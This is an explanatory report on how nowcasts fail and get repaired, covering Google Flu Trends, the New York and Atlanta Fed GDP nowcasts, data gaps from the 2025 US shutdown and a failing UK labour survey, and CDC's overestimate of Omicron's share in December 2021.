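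Researchers still test such systems by comparing real-time estimates with later, fuller data. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) did this for the 2025 season. Real-time estimates of COVID-19 hospitalisations were higher than the end-of-season ones in most rounds. Those for flu and RSV were closer because hospitals revised the data less. The largest disagreements came near the peaks, when the real-time estimates suggested the epidemics were still growing.

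### A correction worked by hand

Martin and colleagues used a correction simple enough to do on paper. It starts from last week's official figure and moves it up or down according to the change in Google's estimate:

corrected estimate = last week's official figure × (1 + c × relative change in Google's estimate)

If c is 1, the correction uses Google's percentage changes in full but does not use the level of its estimates. Martin and colleagues found that a c of 0.65 fitted best, so a 10 percent rise in Google's estimate counted as a 6.5 percent rise in illness. In the invented example below, searches overstate illness by 50 percent every week except week 4, when a news story frightens healthy people into searching.

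| Week | Raw estimate | Official figure (a week later) | Last figure carried forward | Corrected, c = 1 | Corrected, c = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

In week 3 the raw estimate rises by 25 percent, from 3.6 to 4.5. With c at 1, the correction raises the last official figure, 2.4, by 25 percent and gives 3.0, which is exactly right. In week 4 the raw estimate doubles, so the corrected one doubles too, to 6.0, when the true figure is 3.3. The following week the scare is over and searches fall by 43 percent. The correction applies that fall to an official figure that the scare had never raised, and gives 1.9. An official would have seen flu appear to double and then drop by two-thirds,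 when it had barely changed. One bad week of searches makes the first estimate too high and the second too low, and the simple baseline is more accurate in both weeks.

A smaller c makes both errors smaller, but it also slows the correction when illness really is rising, as in weeks 2 and 3. In week 4, nobody can know which setting is right until the next official figure arrives, because the searches would look the same if illness had doubled. In that case, 6.0 would have been right and the baseline badly wrong.

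A correction that looks only at changes from week to week handles a lasting change better than a brief one. If Google had altered its search page in week 4 and searches had stayed high, the correction would have been wrong once and then recovered. A correction based on the average error over many weeks is hardly affected by a brief scare, but it takes weeks to adjust to a permanent change.

With c at 0.65, Martin and colleagues reduced the sum of squared errors on the real data from 177.4 to 12.1. Using the previous week's official figure as the estimate gave 17.0. The corrected estimates for 2012–13 peaked at 5.9 percent, one week later than CDC's peak of 6.1 percent. The largest error was 1.3 percentage points. When they fitted c using only data from before the 2012–13 season, they got 0.66, so someone who had adopted the rule in the autumn of 2012 would have avoided nearly all of the overestimate.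 The result still benefits from some hindsight, because they chose the form of the rule after that season.

But the best value of c varied from 0.35 to 1.0 across the ten regions, and the best national value rose to 1.1 when Google replaced its model in 2013. The old value still worked fairly well that season, but the rise shows that a correction can go out of date when the company behind the estimate changes its model.

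### Models that refit themselves

Other researchers went further and refitted the whole model as new data arrived. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* (Preis and Moat, 2014) combined Google's estimates with past official figures and fitted the model each week to the most recent 4, 8, 16 or 32 weeks of data. The mean absolute error was between 16.0 and 52.7 percent lower than that of a model that used official figures alone.

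The largest improvement came with the 4-week window, mostly because the comparison model performed poorly with so little data. The combined model had a lower median error with a 32-week window (0.067) than with a 4-week one (0.082), so a large percentage improvement can simply reflect a weak comparison model. Preis and Moat also used revised CDC figures, which made their test easier than live use would have been.

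ARGO, the model from Yang and colleagues, came the following year. It estimates this week's ILI share, on the log-odds scale, from the previous 52 weekly figures and the current volume of 100 search terms:

y(t) = constant + Σ aⱼ × y(t − j) + Σ bᵢ × Xᵢ(t) + error

Here y is the ILI share, Xᵢ is the log volume of search term i, and the a's and b's are weights. The model refits these weights each week to the latest 104 weeks of data. With 152 weights and only 104 data points, ordinary regression would have no unique solution. ARGO therefore adds a penalty for the total size of the weights, which sets most of them to zero. It kept an average of 14 of the 100 search terms each week, and it often dropped accidental matches such as "basketball standings".

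From 2009 to 2015 ARGO's typical error was 0.61 times that of the baseline, and it beat the baseline in every season. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with the unrevised figures available at the time and got almost the same accuracy. They also tried a simpler remedy, a regression on Google's published estimate and the last three official figures. In 2012–13 its error was 1.28 times the baseline's, so recalibration alone did not always beat the baseline.

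ARGO's misses resemble those in the worked example. It underestimated flu in the week the 2009 pandemic began, because data from past seasons biased the estimate towards normal levels for May. By the next week, it was giving less weight to past figures and more to searches, and its accuracy recovered. In 2012–13, a surge in searches made it miss the peak by one week. Yang and colleagues expected ARGO to adjust quickly to any future change in Google's search page, but a retrospective test could not show that it would.

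Some of the original critics, Lazer and three of his 2014 co-authors, later helped build a search-based model. *Survey data and human computation for improved flu tracking* (Wojcik, Bijral and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people with flu symptoms search more, which Google had not done. The team surveyed 654 people who had agreed to let researchers track their browsing. Those with symptoms in the household were about 1.6 times as likely to make a relevant search, though the margin of error ran from 1.05 to 2.3. Fathers searched far more when their children were ill, whereas mothers searched a lot either way. The team then had people read the searches and discard ones like "Obama sore throat", and weighted the rest to match the population.

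Adding this signal to a strong model of past CDC figures reduced the typical error from 0.261 to 0.234 percentage points, or about 10 percent. The error fell by 15 percent for estimates two weeks ahead of the official data. The model of past figures alone beat every other national model tested, including an ARGO-type model that used hand-checked searches. Search data were useful, but they improved a good baseline much less than the early enthusiasm had suggested.

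### How flu estimates use searches now

In 2021, CDC's yearly flu forecasting challenge switched its target from the ILI share, which Google had estimated, to hospital admissions for flu. CDC now collects weekly forecasts from about 30 academic and industry teams and combines them into one, according to *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026). Combining many models limits how much any one model's errors can affect the final forecast.

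Search data can still help predict the new target, but only after extensive cleaning. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, whose three authors include two of ARGO's, tested data from Google's public tool for tracking searches on US admissions from October 2022 to April 2024. Adding raw search data to a standard forecasting model increased its mean squared error by 54 percent nationally and by an average of 22 percent across the states. Cleaned data reduced the error by 58 percent nationally and by an average of 24 percent across the states. The national gain is less certain than its size suggests, because one of two statistical tests found no significant difference.

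Most of the national gain came from grouping related terms. Google Trends shows a zero when too few people in a place search for something, and requesting several terms together brings the total above that threshold. The researchers also smoothed the series, using only past data, and removed long-term trends. Between February 11 and April 21, 2024, the share of zeros in their downloads of the same 161 search terms rose from 64 to 87 percent, probably because Google had changed its method again.

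Other recent results are mixed. *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025) describes a neural network whose developers tried adding search data. Searches correlated strongly with hospitalizations, but adding them helped only slightly while admissions were rising and made the forecasts worse at the peak and afterwards, so the developers left them out. In England, *Evaluating Google Trends as a proxy for symptom incidence* compared searches with a community symptom survey during the winter of 2023–24 and found that the timing, shape and number of peaks matched. This suggests that searches may help spot a wave, but Google Flu Trends also rose and fell with the official figures while getting their level badly wrong.

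Mesquita, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning from pandemics* that researchers no longer ask whether searches are useful, but which ones to choose. They propose choosing them using data from a pandemic, when illness and public alarm are both intense but do not follow the same course. They grouped 42 flu-related terms by how searches for them moved during the 2009 pandemic, then tested the groups on later flu seasons up to 2019. A selected group gave more accurate and steadier estimates than all the terms together. This addresses the weakness that recalibration leaves open, because a model that ignores news-driven searches needs less correction during the next scare, though the method has not yet been tested in live use during one.

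Health agencies have used search data to supplement their other sources. Public Health England worked with University College London on FluDetector, which estimated flu-like illness from a sample of 10 to 15 percent of Google queries. *flu detectors* (2020), a blog post on the site of Public Health England's successor, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), describes the project as a way to enhance existing surveillance. UKHSA's *National flu and COVID-19 surveillance report* (2026) for early January uses laboratory tests, visits to family doctors, and hospital and intensive care admissions as its headline flu indicators.

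The same report shows why search data remain attractive for tracking flu. Among volunteers in a weekly online survey who had flu-like symptoms, only 14 percent had contacted a health service. Official figures based on doctor visits miss the rest, some of whom will have looked up their symptoms online.

### Which lesson survives

Adding search data improved on official figures alone in most of the careful tests, often by 10 to 25 percent, so the evidence does not support the popular conclusion that searches are useless for tracking flu. For years, Google published the estimate that failed as a standalone figure, without feeding CDC's latest figures back into it or having a rule for what to do when last week's official number was more accurate.

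Ordinary checks would have prevented most of the failure. A yearly comparison with the baseline would have shown by the spring of 2012 that the model was failing, and a weekly correction would have removed most of the error the following winter. Neither check required knowing why the searches had changed, which researchers still disagree about. But these checks would not have given the right answer in the first week of a pandemic or a news scare, when officials most want an early estimate.

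All of these remedies also depended on CDC continuing to publish a reliable figure each week. If health agencies had closed ILINet because Google Flu Trends was successful early on, they would have lost both the evidence that its estimates were wrong and the data needed to correct them.

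## Have official economic nowcasts broken down too?

Central banks also nowcast, using published methods and official data, but two of their best-known nowcasts of US economic growth have gone wrong. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York stopped publishing its estimate for two years because of the pandemic, and a surge in gold imports distorted the Atlanta Fed's estimate in early 2025. In both cases, later official figures showed how large the error was, but statistical agencies in the US and the UK have not always been able to produce such figures.

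### Thirty-five series and a few hidden factors

The New York Fed launched its Staff Nowcast in April 2016. It gives a weekly estimate of growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes its own first estimate about a month after each quarter ends.

The nowcast is a *dynamic factor model*. Many economic series rise and fall together, because in a recession firms hire fewer people, build fewer houses and order fewer machines. The model assumes that a few common factors, which nobody can observe directly, drive most of these movements. Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*, describe the current version, which has 35 series and five factors. Apart from a term for long-run growth, each series follows the same equation:

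value this month = its average + sum of (loading × factor) + its own error

A loading measures how strongly a series responds to a factor. All 35 series respond to a global factor, and job-market series also respond to a labor factor. "Dynamic" means the factors depend on their own past values, which lets the model fill in months that have no data yet.

The model predicts each data release, and only the difference between the release and the prediction changes its estimate of GDP growth. Economists call this difference "news". Suppose the model predicted that industrial production would rise 0.2 percent, and it actually rose 0.7 percent. If the weight on that series is 0.3, the growth estimate goes up by 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15 percentage points.

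This works well when surprises are of a familiar size. But in April 2020, US employers cut about 20 million jobs. A weight suited to surprises of 100,000 jobs makes a surprise of 20 million change the nowcast 200 times as much.

The pandemic also made the weights hard to estimate. The old version used only the latest 15 years of data and treated the typical size of shocks as constant. Standard methods of this kind penalize squared errors, so one miss 20 times the usual size counts as much as 400 ordinary ones. A few months of lockdown and reopening could therefore outweigh all the other years and leave the model with weights that suited only those months.

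The New York Fed suspended its nowcast in early September 2021, about 18 months after the pandemic began. In its notice, the bank cited uncertainty around the pandemic and "the consequent volatility in the data". The Reuters columnist McGeever wrote at the time that other major institutions had not done the same. According to MNI's *NY Fed Nowcast Report Suspension*, the bank said it would keep working on its methods.

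### The relaunch, and a test on 2020

The nowcast returned on September 8, 2023. The New York Fed (2023) stressed two changes, time-varying parameters and real-time outlier detection. In the new version, the typical size of the shocks to each factor and each series can drift from month to month. If one series keeps producing large misses, the model treats it as noisier and gives its surprises less weight. The model can also mark a single month as an outlier and treat that month's shock as coming from a distribution two to five times as wide as usual.

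Almuzara and colleagues also added a "COVID" factor that operates only from March to September 2020. They extended the data back to 1985 and now publish probability bands around each estimate.

To test the new version, they reconstructed the estimates it would have produced week by week, using the data available at the time. These are the results for the second quarter of 2020, at annual rates:

| Time of update | Main reason for the change | Growth estimate |
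|---|---|---|
| Before April | – | 1.4% |
| April 3 | New parameter estimates, with the COVID factor | −2.2% |
| Mid-April | Two manufacturing surveys | −16.4% |
| Early May | April job losses | −143.1% |
| Next update | A better manufacturing survey and revised outliers | −105.4% |
| Final | May jobs data and further outlier revisions | −36.6% |
| BEA's first estimate | – | −32.9% |

Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, presented the test as a sign of the model's flexibility, and the final estimate was quite close for such an extreme quarter. But a growth rate of −143.1 percent is impossible, because an economy that stopped producing anything would have a growth rate of −100 percent. The equation can produce such a figure because it is linear and has no lower limit.

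The probability bands were also far too narrow. The 68 percent band was about 6.5 points wide after the April update, a few weeks before the estimate fell by more than 120 points. By the end of the quarter it was 2.8 points wide, and BEA's figure was outside it. In the third quarter, the final estimate was 24.9 percent with a band 2.7 points wide, and BEA's figure was again outside the band, at 33.1 percent. An official who relied on the bands would have been much too confident in both quarters.

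The test also benefits from hindsight, because nobody in April 2020 could have known to add a factor that would switch off in September. Almuzara and colleagues call the results "historical reconstructions" because the techniques are newer than the data.

In the calmer period from 2006 to 2019, the new version was slightly more accurate than the old one, with a typical final error of about 1.1 percentage points compared with 1.2. From late 2020 to early 2023, its typical final error was 2.8 points, and the estimates made the day before BEA's release were less accurate than those made a month earlier. For the first two quarters of 2022, its final estimates showed growth of 4.1 and 1.9 percent, but BEA first reported declines of 1.4 and 0.9 percent.

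Their figures also let us compare the nowcast with simple baselines. Over the nine quarters from the start of 2021, the reconstructed nowcast had a typical error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.8 for carrying forward the last official figure and 3.1 for guessing 2 percent growth every time. The repair gave the New York Fed a model it could run on pandemic data, but in the volatile period that followed, it was barely more accurate than guessing 2 percent every time.

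Its record since the relaunch is mixed. In mid-April 2025 it put first-quarter growth at about 2.6 percent, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *GDPNow* (2025), but BEA's first figure two weeks later was −0.3 percent. The same blog's *GDP Forecasts for 2025Q4* (2026) found that the nowcast had understated growth "pretty significantly" in the middle quarters of 2025.

The New York Fed's nowcast did better in early 2026. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated hourly bets on GDP using estimates from several forecasters, including four AI models with web search. The New York Fed's estimates earned the highest return, ahead of those from the Atlanta Fed and all four AI models. But GDP comes out only once a quarter, so thousands of hourly bets amount to very few independent tests.

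### Gold bars in the trade figures

The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow instead imitates BEA's method, estimating 13 components of GDP from monthly data and adding them up. The Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* (2026) puts the average error of the model's final estimates since 2011 at 0.77 percentage points.

One component is net exports, which is exports minus imports. Imports are subtracted because other components already include them. If an American buys an imported phone for $500, consumer spending rises by $500, and subtracting $500 of imports leaves GDP unchanged, as it should, since the phone wasn't made in the US.

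Gold that people hold as an investment is an exception. When an owner moves a bar from a vault in London to one in New York, BEA counts it neither as consumer spending nor as investment, so it leaves the bar out of imports too. GDPNow subtracted the import even though no matching purchase had been counted. This hardly mattered while gold imports were $1 billion to $4 billion a month. But in late 2024 owners began shipping gold to the US because they expected tariffs, and gold imports reached $13.2 billion in December and $32.6 billion in January.

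On February 28, 2025, GDPNow's estimate for the first quarter fell from growth of 2.3 percent to a decline of 1.5 percent. In the Atlanta Fed's account of the episode, *GDPNow*, Pendered (2025) reports that gold made up 60 percent of the January increase in the goods trade deficit.

GDPNow's arithmetic was correct throughout, but the meaning of one input had changed. A jump in imports of "industrial supplies and materials" had usually come from materials for industry, but this time it came mostly from gold bars. Nobody could have detected this change, known as concept drift, from the total alone.

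Even GDPNow's creator had trouble finding the detail. Higgins (2025) explains in *The Switch* that the early trade report gives only the total for industrial supplies, which includes gold bars under the heading "finished metal shapes". The full report came out on March 6, but its line for gold left out the bars. They appeared only in a separate BEA measure, released 90 minutes later. Swiss customs data, which often come out a week or more before the early US trade report, offered an earlier clue. Refiners in Switzerland were recasting bars for the New York market, and Swiss gold exports to the US rose from under $400 million a month in early 2024 to $17.2 billion in January 2025.

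Higgins also calculated how much gold imports could affect the growth estimate. If they had stayed at their January and February average, they would have been $22.2 billion a month above the previous quarter's level, or about $266 billion a year, roughly 0.9 percent of US GDP. Growth rates are annualized, which multiplies a one-quarter change by about four, so the effect on the growth estimate would be 3.6 percentage points. The actual adjustment was a little more than half as large, partly because GDPNow forecast lower gold imports for March.

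The Atlanta Fed has a rule against changing GDPNow's code mid-quarter, which it had broken only once before, in 2020. On March 6 it began publishing a gold-adjusted estimate alongside the standard one, and it made the adjusted version the standard on April 30, when it started work on the next quarter.

BEA's first estimate for the quarter, released the same morning, was a decline of 0.3 percent (*Gross Domestic Product, 1st Quarter 2025 (Advance Estimate)*, 2025). The final standard estimate had been −2.7 percent and the gold-adjusted one −1.5 percent (investingLive, 2025), so gold explains only half of the 2.4-point error. Higgins had warned a week earlier that even the adjusted estimate might be too low, because it fitted poorly with factory output. He also noted that the monthly data did not cover about a fifth of business inventories, where some of the other imports may have ended up.

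GDPNow at least correctly estimated that GDP had shrunk, whereas the New York Fed's mid-April estimate was 2.9 percentage points too high. BEA's final revision that June increased the decline slightly, to 0.5 percent, according to ABA Banking Journal's *GDP decreased 0.5% in Q1* (2025). The decline was a poor guide to the state of the economy, because consumer spending and private fixed investment together grew by 3.0 percent, about as fast as in the quarter before.

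### Repairs that outsiders could follow

The Atlanta Fed identified the gold problem and published a partial fix within a week, while researchers still disagree about why Google Flu Trends failed. Much of this difference is due to what each organization disclosed. Google still keeps its list of queries secret. GDPNow's website shows how much each component contributes to the estimate, so anyone could see in February 2025 that the problem was in net exports. The Atlanta Fed does not share its code, but it publishes the input data, the parameters and every past estimate in a spreadsheet.

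The New York Fed told users when it stopped trusting its model, and it documented the replacement in a paper with the full equations and a table of its errors. The −143.1 percent figure comes from that paper. Google left its 2009 model in place for four years, although the model's estimates were too high in the last two winters and at one point more than double CDC's figure. Google also later mislabeled some of the estimates it published.

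Central banks can justify openness more easily because publishing the weight a nowcast gives to industrial production doesn't change factory output, whereas publishing a list of flu searches can change how people search. Openness let outsiders measure the nowcasts' errors and understand the repairs, as long as BEA's figures were available for comparison, but it did not make either nowcast accurate in a crisis.

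### Months without official figures

The US government shut down on October 1, 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics could not carry out that month's household survey or finish collecting prices. *Phantom Figures* (O'Trakoun, 2025) explains that there is no official inflation or unemployment figure for October 2025 and there never will be. The monthly price index had run without a gap since 1921, and the unemployment rate since 1948.

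Other data could only partly fill the gap. The share of insured workers claiming unemployment benefits stayed at 1.3 percent, but O'Trakoun points out that this measure can miss people who have just entered the workforce and people whose benefits have run out. The official unemployment rate had been rising while that share stayed flat.

The Cleveland Fed needed monthly inflation figures for its own nowcast. Its *Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological Approach* (2025) describes how the staff replaced the missing official figure for October with the model's estimate, then used that estimate and the official November price level to calculate November's inflation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that official prices rose by 0.4 percent from September to November. If the model's estimate for October is 0.3 percent, November gets the remaining 0.1 percent. If prices actually rose by 0.1 percent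 in October and 0.3 percent in November, the October figure is 0.2 percentage points too high and the November figure is 0.2 points too low.

This is a sensible way to keep a model running, and the Cleveland Fed states that the results are not official. But nobody can use them to test the nowcast. October's estimate would be compared with itself, so its error would be zero, and November's error would depend on October's estimate.

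The shutdown also delayed GDP data. BEA published its first third-quarter estimate on December 23, almost eight weeks late. At the end of October, GDPNow's estimate was 3.9 percent, as Fox Business' *Government shutdown blocks key GDP data release* reported. The New York Fed's estimate was 2.35 percent, with a 50 percent band from 1.32 to 3.41, according to the automated news service AllMind AI. Growth turned out to be 4.4 percent, according to The Capital Spectator's *Moderate Growth Still Expected For Delayed US Q4 GDP Report* (2026). By spring 2026, BEA had returned to its usual schedule.

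### A survey that people stopped answering

Official figures can also get worse while agencies keep publishing them. The response rate for the Labour Force Survey, which supplies the UK's unemployment rate, had been falling for years when the pandemic made the problem much worse. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *State of the Statistical System 2026* gives rates of 36.2 percent for early 2020 and 16.7 percent for early 2024. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) suspended publications based on the survey over the quality of its 2023 data, and the figures later lost their status as accredited official statistics. The response rate for the household survey behind the US unemployment rate has also fallen, from over 90 percent in 2010 to below 70 percent, according to the Economics Observatory.

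The British survey has partly recovered. ONS hired more interviewers and approached more households, and the response rate reached 33.4 percent in early 2026. ONS (2026) counted 77,927 responses for the last quarter of 2025, compared with about 44,200 at the low point in 2023 and 84,100 in late 2019. ONS set the recovery back in May and June 2026 by assigning too few interviewers to the survey (UKPOL's *ONS Admits Error Affecting Labour Market Data*).

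The recovery has made employment growth harder to interpret. If the survey had been missing people with jobs, reaching more of them makes employment appear to grow even if no employer has hired anyone. In October 2026 the survey showed 314,000 more employees than a year earlier, while tax records showed 92,000 fewer people on payrolls. ONS said its improvements had probably raised the survey's growth figures temporarily, according to EconoTimes' *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily* (2026). Each household stays in the survey for five quarterly interviews, so some changes need 15 months or more to take full effect.

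The figures continued to conflict in November, when official unemployment fell to 4.6 percent while the number of people claiming unemployment-related benefits rose, according to *We don’t know how many people are unemployed*, a post by a member of parliament (Curtis, 2026).

Benefit claims are an imperfect benchmark too, because rule changes affect them. They rose by about 120,000 in the summer of 2024 after the government changed an earnings threshold. The ONS has begun linking tax records to survey responses to find out who is missing. In *Building a clearer picture of the labour market*, McKeown and Ayoubkhani (2026) describe this work as early-stage research and have not decided whether official statistics should use it.

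### Checking a model against a damaged yardstick

When forecasters compare a nowcast with an official figure, they measure the difference between two errors:

measured error = nowcast's error − official figure's error

Forecasters can ignore the official figure's error if it is small. If it is random and unrelated to the nowcast's error, it makes good models harder to recognize. Suppose one model's typical error is 0.2 points, another's is 0.3, and the official figure's is also 0.3. Measured against the official figure, the models' errors will be about 0.36 and 0.42. The worse model's error is 50 percent larger but looks only 18 percent larger, so forecasters need far more months of data to tell the two models apart.

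A lasting bias is worse, because more months of data do not remove it. Official margins of error do not measure it either. ONS reports that its margins for the employment rate are back to their pre-pandemic width, but they reflect only random variation in who is sampled. A survey that systematically misses certain people can still have narrow margins.

Recalibration would have removed most of Google's error in 2012–13, but it can do harm in this situation. Suppose a forecaster had used payroll records to nowcast the survey's count of employees in 2026. The nowcast would have been about 400,000 below the survey's count, and a correction based on recent errors would have added roughly that number. Once the temporary effect of the survey's recovery wore off, the corrected nowcast would have been too high.

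AI models that search the web depend even more on new official figures for testing. Zhao and colleagues tested theirs only on statistics that agencies had not yet released, because a language model may reproduce older ones from its training data. The best of the four, GPT-5, about matched the consensus of professional forecasters over six months. Forecasters can rerun a factor model on the data available in 2008, but they cannot erase what a language model has learned about later events. Each official figure that goes unpublished therefore removes one of the few clean tests of such a model.

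## What happens when a decision is tied to a nowcast that is wrong?

An error in December 2021 can be tied much more closely to a particular government action than the errors described so far. On December 20, CDC's nowcast put the Omicron variant of the coronavirus at 73 percent of US cases. Three days later, the federal government paused two antibody drugs that did not work against Omicron. On December 28, CDC cut its estimate for the same week to 22.5 percent, so Delta, the older variant that both drugs could treat, had been far more common than the first figure implied.

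### Projecting two weeks without data

Laboratories identify a variant by sequencing the virus's genome from a patient's sample. The median time from taking a sample to having its sequence was 15 days, according to Lambrou, Shirk and colleagues in *Genomic Surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 Variants*, CDC's own account of the period. CDC therefore had very few sequences for the latest two weeks and projected each variant's share for those weeks from 21 weeks of data.

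The method is called multinomial regression. With only two variants, it comes down to one equation:

ln(Omicron's share ÷ Delta's share) = a + b × days

"Multinomial" means that the model handles several variants at once, with an equation like this for each. The growth rate b measures how quickly one variant is replacing another. The ratio of their shares doubles every ln 2 ÷ b days. *Genomic Surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 Variants Circulating in the United States* (Paul, France and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version, which CDC used to follow the Alpha variant. Alpha doubled every 11 days, so a projection of two or three weeks covered about two doublings. Omicron doubled every 3.2 days, so two weeks covered more than four.

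A small error in b, the growth rate, can change the estimate a lot. Omicron's share was about 0.7 percent in the week ending December 4. If the ratio of Omicron to other variants doubles every four days, Omicron's share two weeks later is 7 percent. If it doubles every two days, the share is 47 percent, and if it doubles every day and a half, 82 percent. CDC had to estimate b for a variant that laboratories had first found in the US on December 1.

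The estimates swung in both directions. CDC (2021) first put Omicron at 2.9 percent for the week ending December 11, then raised this to about 13 percent, according to the Associated Press' *Omicron sweeps across nation, now 73% of new US COVID cases* (2021). The intervals for the next two weeks come from a post by Politico reporter David Lim, reproduced by the partisan website Twitchy (2021). Reuters' *Omicron estimated to be 95.4% of coronavirus variants in U.S., CDC says* (2022) gives the revision for Christmas week, and Zhao and Liu's *Analysis of distribution characteristics of COVID-19 in America* (2022) gives a later CDC figure for the week ending December 18.

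| Week ending | First nowcast (95% interval) | Revised a week later | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 11 | 2.9% | 12.6% | – |
| December 18 | 73.2% (34–94.9%) | 22.5% (15.4–31.5%) | 40.6% |
| December 25 | 58.6% (41.5–74%) | 77% | – |

CDC's revised estimate of 22.5 percent fell well outside the first interval, although its spokeswoman, Jasmine Reed, told Fox News that there had been "a wide predictive interval posted in last week's chart". The later figure of 40.6 percent is inside the first interval and above the top of the revised one. By that figure, CDC's first estimate was about 33 points too high and its correction was about 18 points too low.

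A 95 percent interval should miss about one time in 20. Two of the three intervals in the table that we can compare with a later figure missed. The sample is very small and the misses are related, but an official had good reason to treat CDC's intervals as too narrow while Omicron was spreading this fast.

### Why the first estimate was too high

Laboratories had been looking for Omicron, which probably inflated its share. A common PCR test is designed to detect three pieces of the virus's genome, but a mutation in Omicron makes it miss one of them, a result called *S-gene target failure*. In early December, health departments sequenced samples with this result first. Krista Queen, who runs coronavirus sequencing at a Louisiana university, told Popular Science (*Why it's so hard to make quick, accurate estimates*) that this was one reason CDC had to adjust its numbers.

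If laboratories are twice as likely to sequence an Omicron sample as a Delta sample, the measured ratio of Omicron to Delta is twice the true one, and the equation puts the estimate one doubling time, or 3.2 days, ahead of the epidemic. If this preference grows from week to week, the model also counts some of that change as faster spread, and the projection magnifies the error.

CDC had been correcting for one laboratory's surplus of these samples since at least the spring, but Lambrou and colleagues still list such selection as a limitation, along with the small number of early sequences. Selection cannot be the whole explanation, because it pushes estimates up, and the first nowcast for December 11, the revision for December 18 and the first nowcast for December 25 were all too low. An unstable growth rate, estimated from very few sequences, fits the whole pattern better.

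Comparing the growth rate implied by CDC's figures with data from other countries could have caught the error before the pause. Outside the Beltway's *Omicron Now 73% of US COVID Cases [Or Not?]* quotes Ari Allyn-Feuer, an AI engineer at a drug company, who calculated that CDC's figures implied a doubling time of about 36 hours. Data from Britain and Denmark suggested two to four days. Even if we start from CDC's 12.6 percent for the previous week, a two-day doubling time gives only 62 percent, and a four-day one gives 33 percent. Allyn-Feuer blamed a software bug. CDC's explanation was that Omicron was growing very fast and that the samples that arrived later contained less of it.

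Much of the uncertainty also did not reach the public. Medical Xpress' *CDC lowers estimate of Omicron's prevalence in U.S* (2021) quotes the virologist David O'Connor, who told the *New York Times*, "The 73% got a lot more attention than the confidence intervals." The Week's *CDC makes 'significant' slash to estimate of Omicron's prevalence nationwide* reported that experts were not surprised by the revision but thought CDC "did a poor job" of conveying the uncertainty. If we treat the error as bell-shaped on the log-odds scale, the published interval implied roughly a one-in-seven chance that Delta still caused most infections.

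A year later, CDC's overestimate of XBB.1.5 also relied on a long projection. CDC's latest measured share, about 4 percent, came from a week that ended three weeks before the week it was estimating.

### From a federal pause to cancelled infusions

The two treatments were REGEN-COV, from Regeneron, and a combination of bamlanivimab and etesevimab from Eli Lilly. Both are monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made proteins that attach to the virus and block it. Clinics usually give them by infusion to high-risk patients soon after a positive test. A third antibody treatment, sotrovimab, still worked against Omicron in the laboratory, but the government had only 55,000 doses to send out that week and expected 300,000 more in January.

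On December 22, Wisconsin's health department told doctors that both older treatments might do little against Omicron but still recommended using them (Wisconsin DHS, 2021). The next day, the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced through its preparedness office that it would pause further allocations of both treatments "pending updated data from the CDC" (Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update*, 2021).

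HHS had paused new supplies of the two drugs, but Maryland told treatment sites to stop giving them. Its health department informed doctors of this on December 23, writing that Omicron was now the dominant variant in the state. Ron Elfenbein, who runs two antibody clinics there, told Fox News that he cancelled infusions for about 250 people over the following week. CDC's next estimate for Maryland's region was 57.7 percent Omicron. If his patients resembled the region's cases, about 100 of the 250 had Delta and could have benefited. That number is only a rough guide, because CDC's estimate of Omicron's share was probably too low.

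Elsewhere, treatment continued from existing stocks. US hospitals used about 153,000 courses of the two treatments from December 22 to January 4, close to the 169,000 used in two weeks near the height of the Delta wave, according to KFF Health News' *Patient, Beware*. The pause therefore seems to have done most of its harm where a state turned it into a ban or a clinic had run out of doses, but nobody has counted the patients affected.

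On December 29, the day after CDC's revision, HHS changed the rule to withhold the drugs only from states where Omicron exceeded 80 percent of cases. Even in those states, clinics that could tell the variants apart could keep using them. Gigafact's *Did Biden pause distribution of some COVID-19 monoclonal antibody treatments?* (2022) dates the end of the pause to that day, while KFF Health News and BioPharma Dive date it to December 31. The two dates probably refer to different steps, because HHS's *Distribution and Administration of COVID-19 Therapeutics* (2022) describes new guidance on December 31 that let every state order both treatments. If so, the 80 percent rule lasted about two days.

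In the same slides, HHS states that it "never paused allocation" of the drugs to any region, which contradicts its December 23 announcement. HHS may have meant that no scheduled round of allocations fell within the pause. On January 10, Texas DSHS's *COVID-19 Therapeutics Provider Weekly News Digest* (2022) still told clinics that HHS had paused all shipments.

The 80 percent rule also required a current estimate for each state, which CDC did not produce. According to Lambrou and colleagues, the nowcast covered the country and ten multi-state regions. For single states, CDC published only a four-week average that ended two weeks before the present. A variant that doubled every 3.2 days could go from rare to dominant before that average showed it. HHS could have applied each region's nowcast to all of its states, but then a state with a late outbreak would have lost the drugs because the variant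 was common in neighboring states.

### How much the 73 percent mattered

HHS justified the pause with correct laboratory evidence that the drugs were unlikely to work against Omicron. Its announcement, as published by FDA, does not mention CDC's first estimate of 73 percent. BioPharma Dive reported that estimate alongside the decision, but no published document shows that officials would have acted differently if it had been 41 percent.

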